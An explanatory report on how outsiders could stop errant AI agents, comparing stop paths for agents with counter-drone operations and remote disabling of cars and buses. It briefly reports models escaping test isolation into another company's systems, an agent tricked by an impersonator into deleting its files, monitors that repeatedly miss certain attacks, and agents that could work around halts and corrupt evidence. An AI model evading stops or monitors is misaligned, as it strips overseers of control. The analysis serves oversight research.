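# Stopping Errant AI Agents from Outside: Lessons from the Remote Disabling of Drones, Vehicles and Industrial Controllers

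## What it takes to stop a machine that someone else runs

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps with little human direction. It can open a browser, edit files, send messages or place an order, then check the result and go on to the next step, whereas a chatbot built on the same model answers a question and waits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and to change things on a computer. Use is spreading quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

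An agent's operator is the person or organisation running it at a given time. An agent is errant when it acts against its operator's intentions, or when it harms others on the operator's instructions. If a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods another company's website with requests, its operator would be glad to switch it off. But a scam agent is following its operator's instructions, so the operator would not want to stop it.

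Operators usually have some means of stopping their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 agents they examined, and four that run autonomously with none documented. An outside party, meaning anyone other than the operator who tries to stop the machine, has no such control. Interest in what outsiders could do grew after two events in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test at OpenAI got past their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, two members of the US House introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

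The problem of stopping a machine that someone else runs is older than AI agents. Armies, police forces and manufacturers already disable drones and road vehicles remotely.

"Kill switch" is the popular name for any mechanism meant to halt a system at once. The name is misleading for agents, which have no single switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that a company can turn off a server, but a strong AI system runs across many. The products sold under the name also belong to the operator, so no one outside the business can use them. The trade publication TechTarget describes them as a separate control layer, outside the model's reasoning, that withdraws the agent's passwords and keys, isolates it, or pauses a single session.

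### Who stands outside, and what each party holds

A model only produces output. When a model is asked to send an email, it emits a request, and a separate, conventional program with access to the mail account sends the email. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) bases much of its analysis on this distinction, because the program will stop when someone revokes its credentials or cuts its connection, whatever the model produces. The paper lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server the program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the chips beneath them and the power supply. Different firms typically control these places, and halting the agent at any one of them leaves something behind.

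| Outside party | What it controls | What a stop there achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | Access to the model, if the model runs on its servers | The agent gets no further output | Instructions the program has already sent |
| Host | Servers and network connection | The program halts | The chance of a restart on someone else's servers |
| Affected third party | Its own systems and accounts | The agent loses that one target | The agent, still running everywhere else |
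| State | Legal force over people and firms within its reach | The others have to act | Whatever lies abroad, or happens before the order arrives |

The maker looks best placed to stop an agent. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Access to those models is therefore a chokepoint, something the machine needs and another party controls. It is also a single point of failure, since an outage at one maker stops many agents that are working properly. But "the maker" is often several firms. For example, HubSpot's agent builder runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure the agents, so neither the platform nor the customer fully sees what the other has contributed.

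The model is a weaker chokepoint when it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its files and its maker cannot switch off the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. The files cannot be recalled, but the paper overstates the loss of control in many everyday cases, because operators often rent an open-weight model from a hosting company that can close their accounts. Outsiders lose this means of control only when the operator runs the model on its own hardware.

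States seldom hold any of the machinery themselves, but they have power over those who do and could extend that power to the hardware. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the options, from inspecting data centres to chips with built-in controls, and note that authorities must know where the hardware is before they can shut it down. They rate tracking chip shipments as ready to use now, but say that location tracking built into the chips does not even have a working prototype.

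### Four acts that go by one name

People say "stop the machine" and mean any of four things.

Asking means sending the machine a request or command and relying on it to comply. A long-standing example on the web is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Staufer and colleagues found that agents acting on a user's behalf often ignore it. Asking is easy and gentle, but how well it works depends on the machine's design.

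Cutting off a machine means removing something it needs, such as model access, a credential, a server or a radio link. Jamming, which drowns out a radio signal so that it can't be received, is one way to do this. The machine doesn't have to cooperate, but what it does next depends on its design rather than on the party that cut it off. An agent that loses one tool may retry, or find another that does the same job.

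Takeover means replacing the operator's commands with one's own. Unlike cutting the machine off, it gives the outsider some control over how the machine ends up. It often depends on spoofing, which means sending a false signal or command that the machine accepts as real. Any means of access that a rescuer can use is also open to a thief.

A legal order to stop a machine is directed at the person or firm that operates it. The order stops the machine only if the operator is willing and able to carry it out.

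Evidence about one way of stopping a machine doesn't transfer to another. The fact that a company obeyed a court order doesn't show whether anyone could have cut the system off against the company's will. Similarly, we can learn little from a drone that falls when jammed about how to stop a program that has other routes to the same service.

### The steps of a stop

The stop path is everything a stop command passes through, from the decision to stop a machine until the machine halts. For an outside party, a complete stop takes six steps.

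1. Notice the misbehaviour. Outsiders see only what reaches them. Some failures also have no obvious moment of alarm: Perez describes agents that drift, one sensible-looking step after another, until they cross a line.

2. Identify the machine and its operator. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain why this is hard. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The company hosting the model sees the account and every request to the model but not what the agent does out in the world. Investigators can join the two halves case by case, and the authors' worry is that they can't do it at the speed and volume of agents. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, seven publish stable identifiers that a website can check, and six deliberately look like an ordinary person's browser. When RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise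 put participants in the place of US security chiefs facing a global cyberattack by rogue agents, working out who was behind it emerged as a key need.

3. Reach it. There has to be a working channel to the machine, to a chokepoint or to the operator, and it has to work in time.

4. Have the command accepted. This takes authentication, checking that a command comes from whom it claims to come from, and authorization, the rule or decision that entitles someone to give it. Perez recounts a case where both were missing: an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If the outsider goes through a host or a maker, the same two checks fall to that company's staff, who must decide whether to believe the caller.

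5. End in a safe state, a condition in which the stopped machine does no further harm. The EU's AI Act requires that certain systems can halt in one and, as Perez points out, never defines it. For an agent the difficulty is the leftovers: messages already sent, payments made, tasks scheduled for tomorrow. Halting the agent undoes none of them.

6. Hold the legal right to act. Breaking into someone else's server to stop an agent may itself be a crime, however good the cause.

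Not every stop needs all six. A company under attack can block the traffic without learning whose agent it was. This protects the company, which may be all it wanted, but leaves the agent free to attack others.

### Why five good steps make a mediocre chain

Here is an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose the first five steps, the technical ones, each succeed 95% of the time and are independent of one another. The chance that all five succeed is

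0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Nearly one in four attempts to stop the machine fails, even though no single step looks bad. For 95% of attempts to succeed, each step would have to work about 99% of the time. The calculation leaves out the legal right to stop the machine because that isn't a matter of chance in the same way.

In practice, the steps are not independent. A network fault can keep the stop command from arriving, as TechTarget warns, and if the monitoring runs over the same network, the fault also hides the agent's misbehaviour. Perez argues that a capable agent may work around a halt and also corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to halt it, which would damage the first and third steps together. Some steps also conflict. The agent keeps acting while the operator's identity is checked. A stricter check on commands prevents more false stops (halts that should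 not have happened) but causes more missed stops (needed halts that did not happen).

Even within a single step, failures are concentrated in particular cases. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring missed twenty of them all ten times and caught eight all ten times. If each run had been an independent coin toss, about one attack in a thousand would have escaped ten in a row. Repeating a check helps when a miss is due to chance, but does very little against an attack the monitor can't detect.

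When failures cluster in hard cases, the overall success rate can rise even though those cases usually fail. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time in nine cases out of ten and 59% of the time in the tenth. Each step still averages 95%, but the whole chain now succeeds in about 86% of cases, compared with 77% without clustering. In the hard cases, it succeeds only 7% of the time. These may well be the cases an outside party cares about most, so a good average from routine stops is weak evidence that a stop will work when it matters.

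### What each kind of evidence can show about agents

Field records of drones and road vehicles come closest to the case of an errant AI agent in one respect, because they describe outsiders stopping actual machines, sometimes against the operator's will. But each of those machines has one body in one place, and it does not model the stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Safety engineering adds methods for estimating how often a stop path fails, though its figures mostly cover faults and wear rather than the actions of an opponent. Security tests do involve an opponent. They can prove that someone could forge or block a command on a given system, but they don't show how often this happens.

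Taking down malware may be the best analogy for stopping an AI agent, since outsiders must also deal with many copies on machines they don't own. But an agent can improvise, unlike most malware, which follows fixed instructions.

Incident reports are the only record of AI systems failing in ordinary use. Perez had two AI models code some 1,400 entries in a public incident database and kept 1,213. In about 80% of these, nothing interrupted the system. In the other 241, the interruption came mostly from a company, an agency or a court, and only 32 were built-in technical stops. The database collects things that went wrong, so successful stops are less likely to appear in it, and the 80% cannot serve as a failure rate for stops. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents, and other records of agent incidents are even more limited. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control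 in Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes a table of twelve incidents from 2026, in which one agent was safely stopped, seven were not, and the outcome for four is unknown.

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, such as whether an agent obeys a stop signal when obeying means leaving its task unfinished. They show that a behaviour is possible in a setting designed to produce it. For this reason, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates loss of control as "weakly plausible" on the present evidence. It adds that this evidence does not refute the theoretical arguments, because the tests have gaps and the systems tested may not yet be capable enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds too little evidence to tell how today's test results would carry over to real loss of control. Theory can identify which designs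 would make an agent interruptible, meaning that a legitimate stop takes effect and the agent does not work against it, but measurement is needed to determine whether any agent on the market meets those conditions.

Legal texts set out who may give an order and who must obey it. Perez found binding stop requirements in seven of 40 instruments for governing AI, but a binding requirement does not prove that anyone could carry it out in time.

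## Drones: the record of counter-drone operations

A small drone's operator usually controls it by radio from a distance, and officials who want to stop the drone seldom know who the operator is. They can still stop it by taking over its radio link, jamming the link, or catching or destroying the aircraft.

### Takeover, jamming and destruction

In a takeover, the defender sends the drone substitute commands over its radio link and lands it at a chosen place. The drone lands intact, which is safer for people below and lets investigators examine its flight logs. A takeover works only if the drone has a radio link, the defender's equipment recognises that type of link, and the drone accepts the commands. It may fail against an unfamiliar model because the equipment doesn't recognise the link, or against a drone with strong authentication because the drone rejects the commands.

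Jamming requires less of the drone, which only has to depend on its link. But the defender cannot control what happens next, because the drone does whatever its maker programmed it to do when it loses the signal. It may hover, descend, fly back to its launch point or carry on. Barr (2026), in *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, describes a jammed drone as one that stops moving and comes down. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, adds that where it comes down is a problem. Jamming can also block the many signals that police and organisers need at a stadium.

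A defender can destroy a drone without relying on its electronics. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) lists options including lasers, high-powered microwaves, small interceptor drones that ram the target, and bullets, which are more common on battlefields than at home. The defender has to find the drone, hit it and accept falling wreckage, which is tolerable over a desert. But the former US military chief C.Q. Brown, whom CSIS quotes, noted days before the World Cup that American forces had gained their experience "where you don't have major population centers". Nets partly solve the wreckage problem. One system that the tournament's planners chose fires a tethered net and tows the drone away intact.

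Except for nets, the methods that give an outsider the most control over where a drone ends up also depend most on the drone's own design. Operators have little time to choose between methods. Officials running the tournament's air defence said they had about 90 seconds from detection to decide, according to CSIS.

### What the World Cup figures count

The 2026 World Cup was American agencies' largest test. The US hosted 78 matches in 11 cities over 39 days, and the White House official in charge told Barr that all of them would have counter-drone cover.

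Federal agencies had seized more than 300 drones by 24 June (ABC7 New York, *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup*, 2026) and more than 600 by 6 July (Reuters, *US agencies have seized more than 600 drones near World Cup sites*, 2026). The FBI's final count was more than 1,600 drones detected and more than 700 seized (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026).

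The ratio of the two numbers is about 44%, but this is not the rate at which agencies can stop a drone.

Officers can seize a drone without disabling it remotely, for example by finding the pilot in a car park and confiscating the drone after it lands. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) blurs this distinction. It credits "Ground Intercept Teams" and reports more than 700 seizures, then quotes the FBI director saying that "we took down over 700 drones". It gives no breakdown by method.

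By the start of July, officials had detected 1,139 drones and "mitigated" more than 300 without force, while the FBI had seized more than 500, according to DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized*. If both counts cover the same group of drones, some 200 of the seizures involved no mitigation. DroneDJ takes "without force" as a sign that officials relied heavily on electronic methods, which is plausible, but officials did not disclose the means. Even if all 300 were stopped electronically, that would be only about a quarter of the drones detected.

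The denominator leaves out every drone that the sensors missed, and the totals don't show how many there were. It may also include flights that nobody needed to stop. Ana Healander, whose company Airspace Link ran the shared tracking software in Kansas City, said in The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026) that the drones there included authorised broadcast and police aircraft, and a larger number flown by well-meaning pilots who hadn't checked the restrictions. High-risk flights were "a small slice of the total". The totals also don't report failed attempts, so a drone that resisted a takeover and flew home would be counted among the 1,600 in the same way as one that nobody tried to stop.

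Most importantly, CSIS judged during the tournament that the new arrangements had so far faced only hobbyists, not a hardened threat. A hobbyist flies a standard drone with a standard radio link and has no reason to resist being stopped. The World Cup therefore shows that agencies can deal with hundreds of careless pilots, which is a real achievement, but it provides almost no evidence of how they would deal with a pilot who has prepared for their defences.

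The rarity of dangerous drones creates a second problem, false stops. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 10 of 1,600 detected drones are dangerous, and that officers sort dangerous from harmless correctly 95% of the time. They will flag 9 or 10 of the dangerous drones and also about 80 of the 1,590 harmless ones:

0.05 × 1,590 ≈ 80.

The officers are rarely wrong about any single drone, yet nearly nine in ten of the drones they flag are harmless. Federal policy at the World Cup avoided the need to tell harmless drones from dangerous ones by treating every unauthorised drone as a potential threat. This is reasonable when a false stop means that someone loses a hobby drone, but it would be much less reasonable for machines that do important work.

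Kansas City had a better way to reduce the problem. Seventeen agencies shared one display that identified known aircraft, so an officer could tell a police drone or an Amazon delivery drone from an unknown one. Ground teams had made 48 seizures by 21 July. In Los Angeles, where the FBI held direct command, authorities seized 59 drones during the tournament, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (2026). These figures can't show which city did better, because neither comes with a count of the drones that should have been stopped.

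Outside such events, the most common reason a drone isn't stopped may be that nobody equipped to stop it is there. CSIS reports that since 2018 stadiums and other venues have asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times. Local officers could not legally step in until Congress widened the authority to do so in December 2025.

### What the airport tests found

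Airports have more reason than stadiums to want drones removed, but the equipment that removes them can also do more harm there. In 2018 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to test detection and disabling equipment and make sure that it doesn't endanger ordinary flights. The FAA picked five airports for the tests, including Atlantic City and Seattle-Tacoma, according to its *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*. Testing began only in February 2022, after delays that the transport department's inspector general criticised in a review covered by HSToday.

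Lyons and Patterson (2024), in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, report that the programme included 14,772 flights by 42 drones, from 13 locations and in five flight patterns. The FAA evaluated 21 technologies for detecting drones and nine for disabling them, including by radio takeover and radio interruption. The completion rate was 62% for the detection technologies and 33% (three of nine) for the disabling technologies.

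Lyons and Patterson say the main reasons vendors dropped out were "RF [radio frequency] and performance". They don't say how much of the radio trouble was interference with aviation and how much was equipment that couldn't pick out the drone's signal.

The completion rate indicates how mature the equipment is, but it is weak evidence of reliability in use, because a technology that completed the programme may still have missed many drones. Lyons and Patterson do not report how often the systems missed drones or failed to stop them, though 14,772 flights should be enough to estimate this. The observations they list concern only detection.

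Interference with aircraft has a clearer record, because pilots notice it. On 1 March 2025, about a month after a midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington killed 67 people, crews approaching the airport received false warnings of nearby aircraft. The interference affected at least a dozen flights, some of which broke off their landings, according to a report carried by Air Freight News. Senator Ted Cruz said the Navy and the Secret Service had caused the warnings by testing counter-drone equipment in the same radio band as the collision-warning system.

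The FAA confirmed that it had warned against using that band, but the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the area that day, Flying magazine reported. According to a later letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats, the FAA found that the Secret Service had coordinated with it before deploying a counter-drone system but then operated the system outside the agreed requirements. If the finding is right, the agencies had a procedure, and it failed because the Secret Service didn't follow it.

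Besides the Washington case, equipment for disabling drones has interfered with aviation at Denver and Dallas, according to the acting head of the FAA in an interview covered by Mobility Engineering's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. At the time, the FAA was receiving more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, so leaving the equipment switched off is also risky.

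The FAA is still working out how much interference is acceptable. It ran tests with federal air marshals in May 2026, shortly before the World Cup, to identify radio interference from drone-disabling systems in an airport environment. After more trials at a Florida range in July, Perkins (2026) wrote in *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* that the work had brought the FAA's researchers closer to establishing a threshold for radio emissions, which means they still had none eight years after the order from Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, asked for a broader assessment of how counter-drone technology will affect the systems meant to allow more routine drone traffic. The transport department agreed, but GAO found no such assessment in the drone strategy it received in August 2024 and has kept the recommendation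 open.

### El Paso, February 2026

Interference is at least a technical fault. In El Paso, Texas, the equipment may have worked as designed, and the stop still went wrong.

In January 2026 the Pentagon lent a high-energy anti-drone laser to Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, for use against drug smugglers. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risk to air traffic on 20 February. According to unnamed officials cited by DW, the Army went ahead before the meeting and without the FAA's approval.

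In the second week of February, border officers fired the laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base at El Paso. Late on 10 February the FAA ordered the airspace around the city closed for ten days, but reopened it within hours. It had not warned the mayor or the airport. Airlines cancelled flights, and medical evacuation flights diverted to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. A city councillor estimated that the full ten days could have cost El Paso $40–50 million or more, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*.

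Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave the official explanation the same day. He said that a drug cartel's drone had crossed the border, that the military and the FAA had acted "swiftly", and that "the threat has been neutralized".

On the public evidence, this account of a cartel drone was probably wrong. In NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an unnamed US official said that the border officers had shot down what they believed to be a cartel drone, but that it now appeared to have been a party balloon. Associated Press later reported that the laser shot had not hit a target. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said that the cartel story was "not what we in Congress have been told". Cartel drones do cross this border often, so the claim was not absurd.

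Duffy later defended the closure, saying that it was not a mistake and that he didn't think poor communication had caused the trouble. Three senior House Democrats, Larsen, Thompson and Smith (2026), complained on 18 February that the departments had given their committees little or no substantive information despite repeated requests.

The second case, on 26 February, is better documented. The military used a laser near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles from El Paso, to bring down a drone belonging to the border agency. The Pentagon, the FAA and the border agency jointly called the target a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace. According to *Flying*, citing *The New York Times*, a preliminary internal report found that the border agency had not told the Pentagon it was flying there, so the military treated the drone as unknown. The FAA closed a smaller area this time, away from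 commercial flights.

The agencies were franker in private. Their leaders acknowledged serious failures between them at a classified briefing on 4 March, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). Cantwell wrote that the uses of the laser did not appear to have dealt with any specific drone threat, and that the first use had probably broken the law. A letter from the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) quotes the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, as saying of El Paso that "it was not well coordinated." Both senators are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, but the admissions they report came from the administration's own officials.

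The same letter sets out the disagreement. The FAA held that it had to close the airspace because the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a safety assessment. A Pentagon nominee testified that coordination had gone on for 14 months and that the law did not require the FAA's approval. Both accounts could be true, since the agencies could have coordinated for 14 months without the FAA getting the data it needed, and a duty to assess a risk together does not give the FAA a veto.

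In April the FAA (2026) announced that it had observed demonstrations of the laser, judged that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft, and signed a safety agreement with the Pentagon. The announcement did not spell out the safeguards, according to a news report carried by CKOM. In June, New Mexico congressman Gabe Vasquez was still asking for a report on the closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

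The laser caused little of this harm. It passed the FAA's assessment two months later, and at Fort Hancock it hit what the crew aimed at. The failures were in identifying the target and settling who was entitled to fire. At least one of the two firings was a false stop, and the other probably was. The FAA added to the disruption in El Paso with a second stop, closing the airspace because it could not tell how dangerous the first was. When several outside parties can each halt something and don't share information, one party's stop can set off another's.

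### Drones that fly without a radio link

Takeover and jamming both work through the radio link between pilot and drone, and the war in Ukraine has made drones without such a link common. A laser does not need the link, so it can at least hit these drones.

Many of the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities are pre-programmed. The crew enters the destination before launch, and the drone steers itself there using satellite navigation and its own motion sensors. It receives no commands from a pilot in flight, so the defender has none to jam or replace. Forged satellite signals can send such a drone off course, but they don't let the defender land it in a chosen place, and it still carries its warhead when it comes down.

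The other kind is controlled by a pilot through an optical fibre, which unspools behind the drone and carries the camera picture one way and commands the other. Russian forces brought these drones into regular use in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. Radio jamming does not affect the signal inside the fibre, and a takeover system has no radio channel for sending its commands. Sensors that find drones by their radio control signals cannot detect them, so the defender may also lose warning of an attack. Both armies have resorted to physical protection, including long tunnels of netting over supply roads and soldiers with shotguns.

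Physical defence can work well with enough practice. CSIS mentions a recent attack in which Ukrainian air defences downed more than three-quarters of the drones, and credits the skill crews had gained in combat more than their hardware. Still, up to a quarter of the drones got past some of the most experienced defenders in the world.

Flying without a radio link has drawbacks. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, and a drone that follows a stored route can't respond to a change of plan. Hobbyists and commercial pilots therefore have good reason to keep the radio, which is why link-based stops work so well against hobbyists. That success is weak evidence that they would work against an enemy, because the pilots whom the defender most needs to stop are the ones willing to accept the drawbacks of cutting the link.

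A takeover works only on a machine that listens for commands and accepts them from strangers. An AI agent receives messages constantly, but a well-designed one should refuse strangers' orders, and a malicious operator can build one that ignores every outside request to stop. If that operator also runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the model's developer has no connection to cut. Such an agent resembles a fibre-guided drone, but the drone needs nothing from anyone else once it is in the air, whereas an agent attacking a company over the internet must keep using networks and accounts that other people control. Those people can cut it off even when nobody can take it over.

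## Road vehicles: the record of remote disabling in service

Many road vehicles have a connection through which the maker, a lender or a fleet company can send commands. An outsider who wants to stop one of these vehicles can go to the company that controls the connection, whereas a counter-drone team has to work through a radio link that the drone's maker did not design for that team's use. The record for road vehicles is therefore largely about how well these companies used their connections.

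### Slowing a stolen car

In 2007 General Motors (GM) announced that OnStar, its subscription service for connected cars, would be able to slow stolen cars remotely, starting with about 20 models for 2009. OnStar helps only after the owner has filed a police report, according to GM Canada's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet described a procedure in which staff check that the owner hasn't opted out of the slowdown, locate the car by satellite and pass its position to the police.

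Officers must be able to see the car before OnStar slows it. An OnStar adviser then flashes the car's exterior lights to show the officers that the signal is reaching the right vehicle. When they say conditions are right, the adviser sends a signal that gradually reduces engine power. After the arrest, OnStar can restore engine power so that police can drive the car away, according to PursuitResponse, a website about police chases.

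The power has to fall gradually because a car that loses power in moving traffic is not safe until it reaches the side of the road, and only the thief can steer it there. GM therefore left the steering and brakes working, as one of its representatives explained in a news report quoted in *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely* (Schneier, 2007). Schneier, who writes about computer security, was not sure the service was a good idea.

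OnStar had slowed stolen cars nearly 250 times by October 2013, and was doing so five to seven times a month, according to Automotive Fleet's *Five Years Later, OnStar Slows Down Car Thieves* (2013). When GM launched the service, American police were starting about 30,000 high-speed chases a year, in which some 300 people died, according to FenderBender's *New OnStar feature slows down thieves by remotely pulling over stolen vehicles*. Even seven slowdowns a month is only 84 a year, or fewer than three for every thousand chases. Because the figures count only slowdowns that took place, they show that the method works when the car has the equipment, the owner has reported the theft and the police have caught up with it, but not how often a chase meets all those conditions.

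Still, this is fully an outside stop, because the car stops against the wishes of the thief driving it. This is possible because someone else set up the car and controls its connection. An AI agent that a criminal runs through an ordinary account with the model's maker is in much the same position as the car.

### Devices that block the starter

Some American lenders require car buyers to accept a starter-interrupt device, which beeps or keeps the car from starting when the lender activates it. insideARM's *CFPB Focuses on Junk Fees, Credit Reporting, and COVID-19 Relief Funds* says that lenders "sometimes" require one but doesn't give a total. One Texas dealership had 1,100 customers with the device in their cars.

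The device acts on a parked car, so it avoids most of the danger of stopping one in traffic. But the car may be parked in a bad place, or its owner may need it to get to work. Belles reports in *Under the Hood* that examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, faulted lenders for "unfairly engaging devices that interfered with driving". In US consumer law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Better authentication would not have prevented these false stops, because the lenders sent the commands themselves, using their own equipment.

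The best-known case of misuse involved the Texas dealership. In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop honking. Police arrested a 20-year-old man whom the dealership, Texas Auto Center, had recently laid off, and charged him with a felony. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reported that drivers had to call tow trucks and lost pay because they couldn't get to work.

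The dealership had closed the man's account when he left. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, by Schneier, quotes a news report in which the dealership's manager said the former employee got in through a colleague's account and at first looked up particular customers by name. He then found the full customer list and began working through it in alphabetical order. He did not need to exploit a software fault, although researchers have found security flaws in other vehicle tracking and control services.

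The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that people first took the trouble for a system failure, and that it ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. A malicious stop sent through the proper channel looks the same as a malfunction to a stranded driver, and perhaps also to the company.

The OnStar procedure and the Austin system used similar technology but differed in who could give the command. OnStar's procedure calls for a report from the owner, an officer who can see the car and an adviser who sends the signal, and it applies to one car at a time. In Austin, a single password was enough to disable every car on the list. A company that can halt many AI agents at once faces the same choice. If one employee can halt them all, the company can act quickly in an emergency, but anyone who obtains that employee's password can also halt them all.

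### The Oslo bus test

A maker can end up able to stop the vehicles it has sold, even if its customers never asked for that. In the summer of 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain. One was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL, and engineers need a physical connection to change its software. The other was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong that receives updates and sends diagnostic data over the mobile network.

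Yutong's maintenance access includes the bus's battery and power management. Ruter concluded that the company could therefore, in theory, disable or stop the bus, according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*. About 850 Yutong buses run in Norway, EVMagz reported. The test also found that the cameras on the buses had no internet connection and could not send pictures.

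Many news reports claimed more than Ruter did. An Associated Press story carried by Newsday opened by saying the test showed that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely, but the Ruter statement it quoted said only that, in theory, the access "could be exploited to affect the bus". The test found a path to the power system, which is weaker evidence than stopping a bus through it.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they concern comfort, displays and diagnostics, not the systems that control the vehicle. The two companies disagree about what an update can reach. It also matters how the approval is enforced. If the bus itself rejects any update that the operator hasn't approved, Yutong can't install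 one on its own. If approval is only a rule that Yutong follows, its customers have to trust the company.

Ruter announced stricter security requirements and stronger protection against hacking. It also informed national and local authorities and said they would have to help with further measures, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo*. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* reported that the findings quickly drew attention elsewhere in Europe, including Denmark and the United Kingdom. A February 2026 commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, still called for greater awareness and suitable policies for vehicles that accept remote updates.

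The VDL bus looks better in this comparison because its maker can't stop it from abroad. But the maker can't repair a dangerous software fault from abroad either, so someone has to visit every bus to fix it. Any connection good enough for urgent repairs is likely to be good enough for stopping the machine, so a buyer who wants remote repairs has to decide how far to trust the party that would be able to stop it.

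### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis are the vehicles most like AI agents. Software chooses each manoeuvre, and a company runs hundreds of copies of it in one city. People step in only when a car sends a request for help. At Waymo, the largest American operator, remote staff answer these requests but don't drive the car. City officials can't command the cars themselves and have to go through the company.

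On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits until they answer.

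Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the failed signals for some hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

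Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help, an average of about two per car. In more than 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. This is consistent with the count of at least 63 retrievals by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA's statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled is wrong because it counts stops as cars.

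Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the problem with dark signals. The total also doesn't show how long each stop lasted beyond the first two minutes. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. It had at first withheld the number of stops as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

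The instances were serious, though that description of their number may be accurate. According to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

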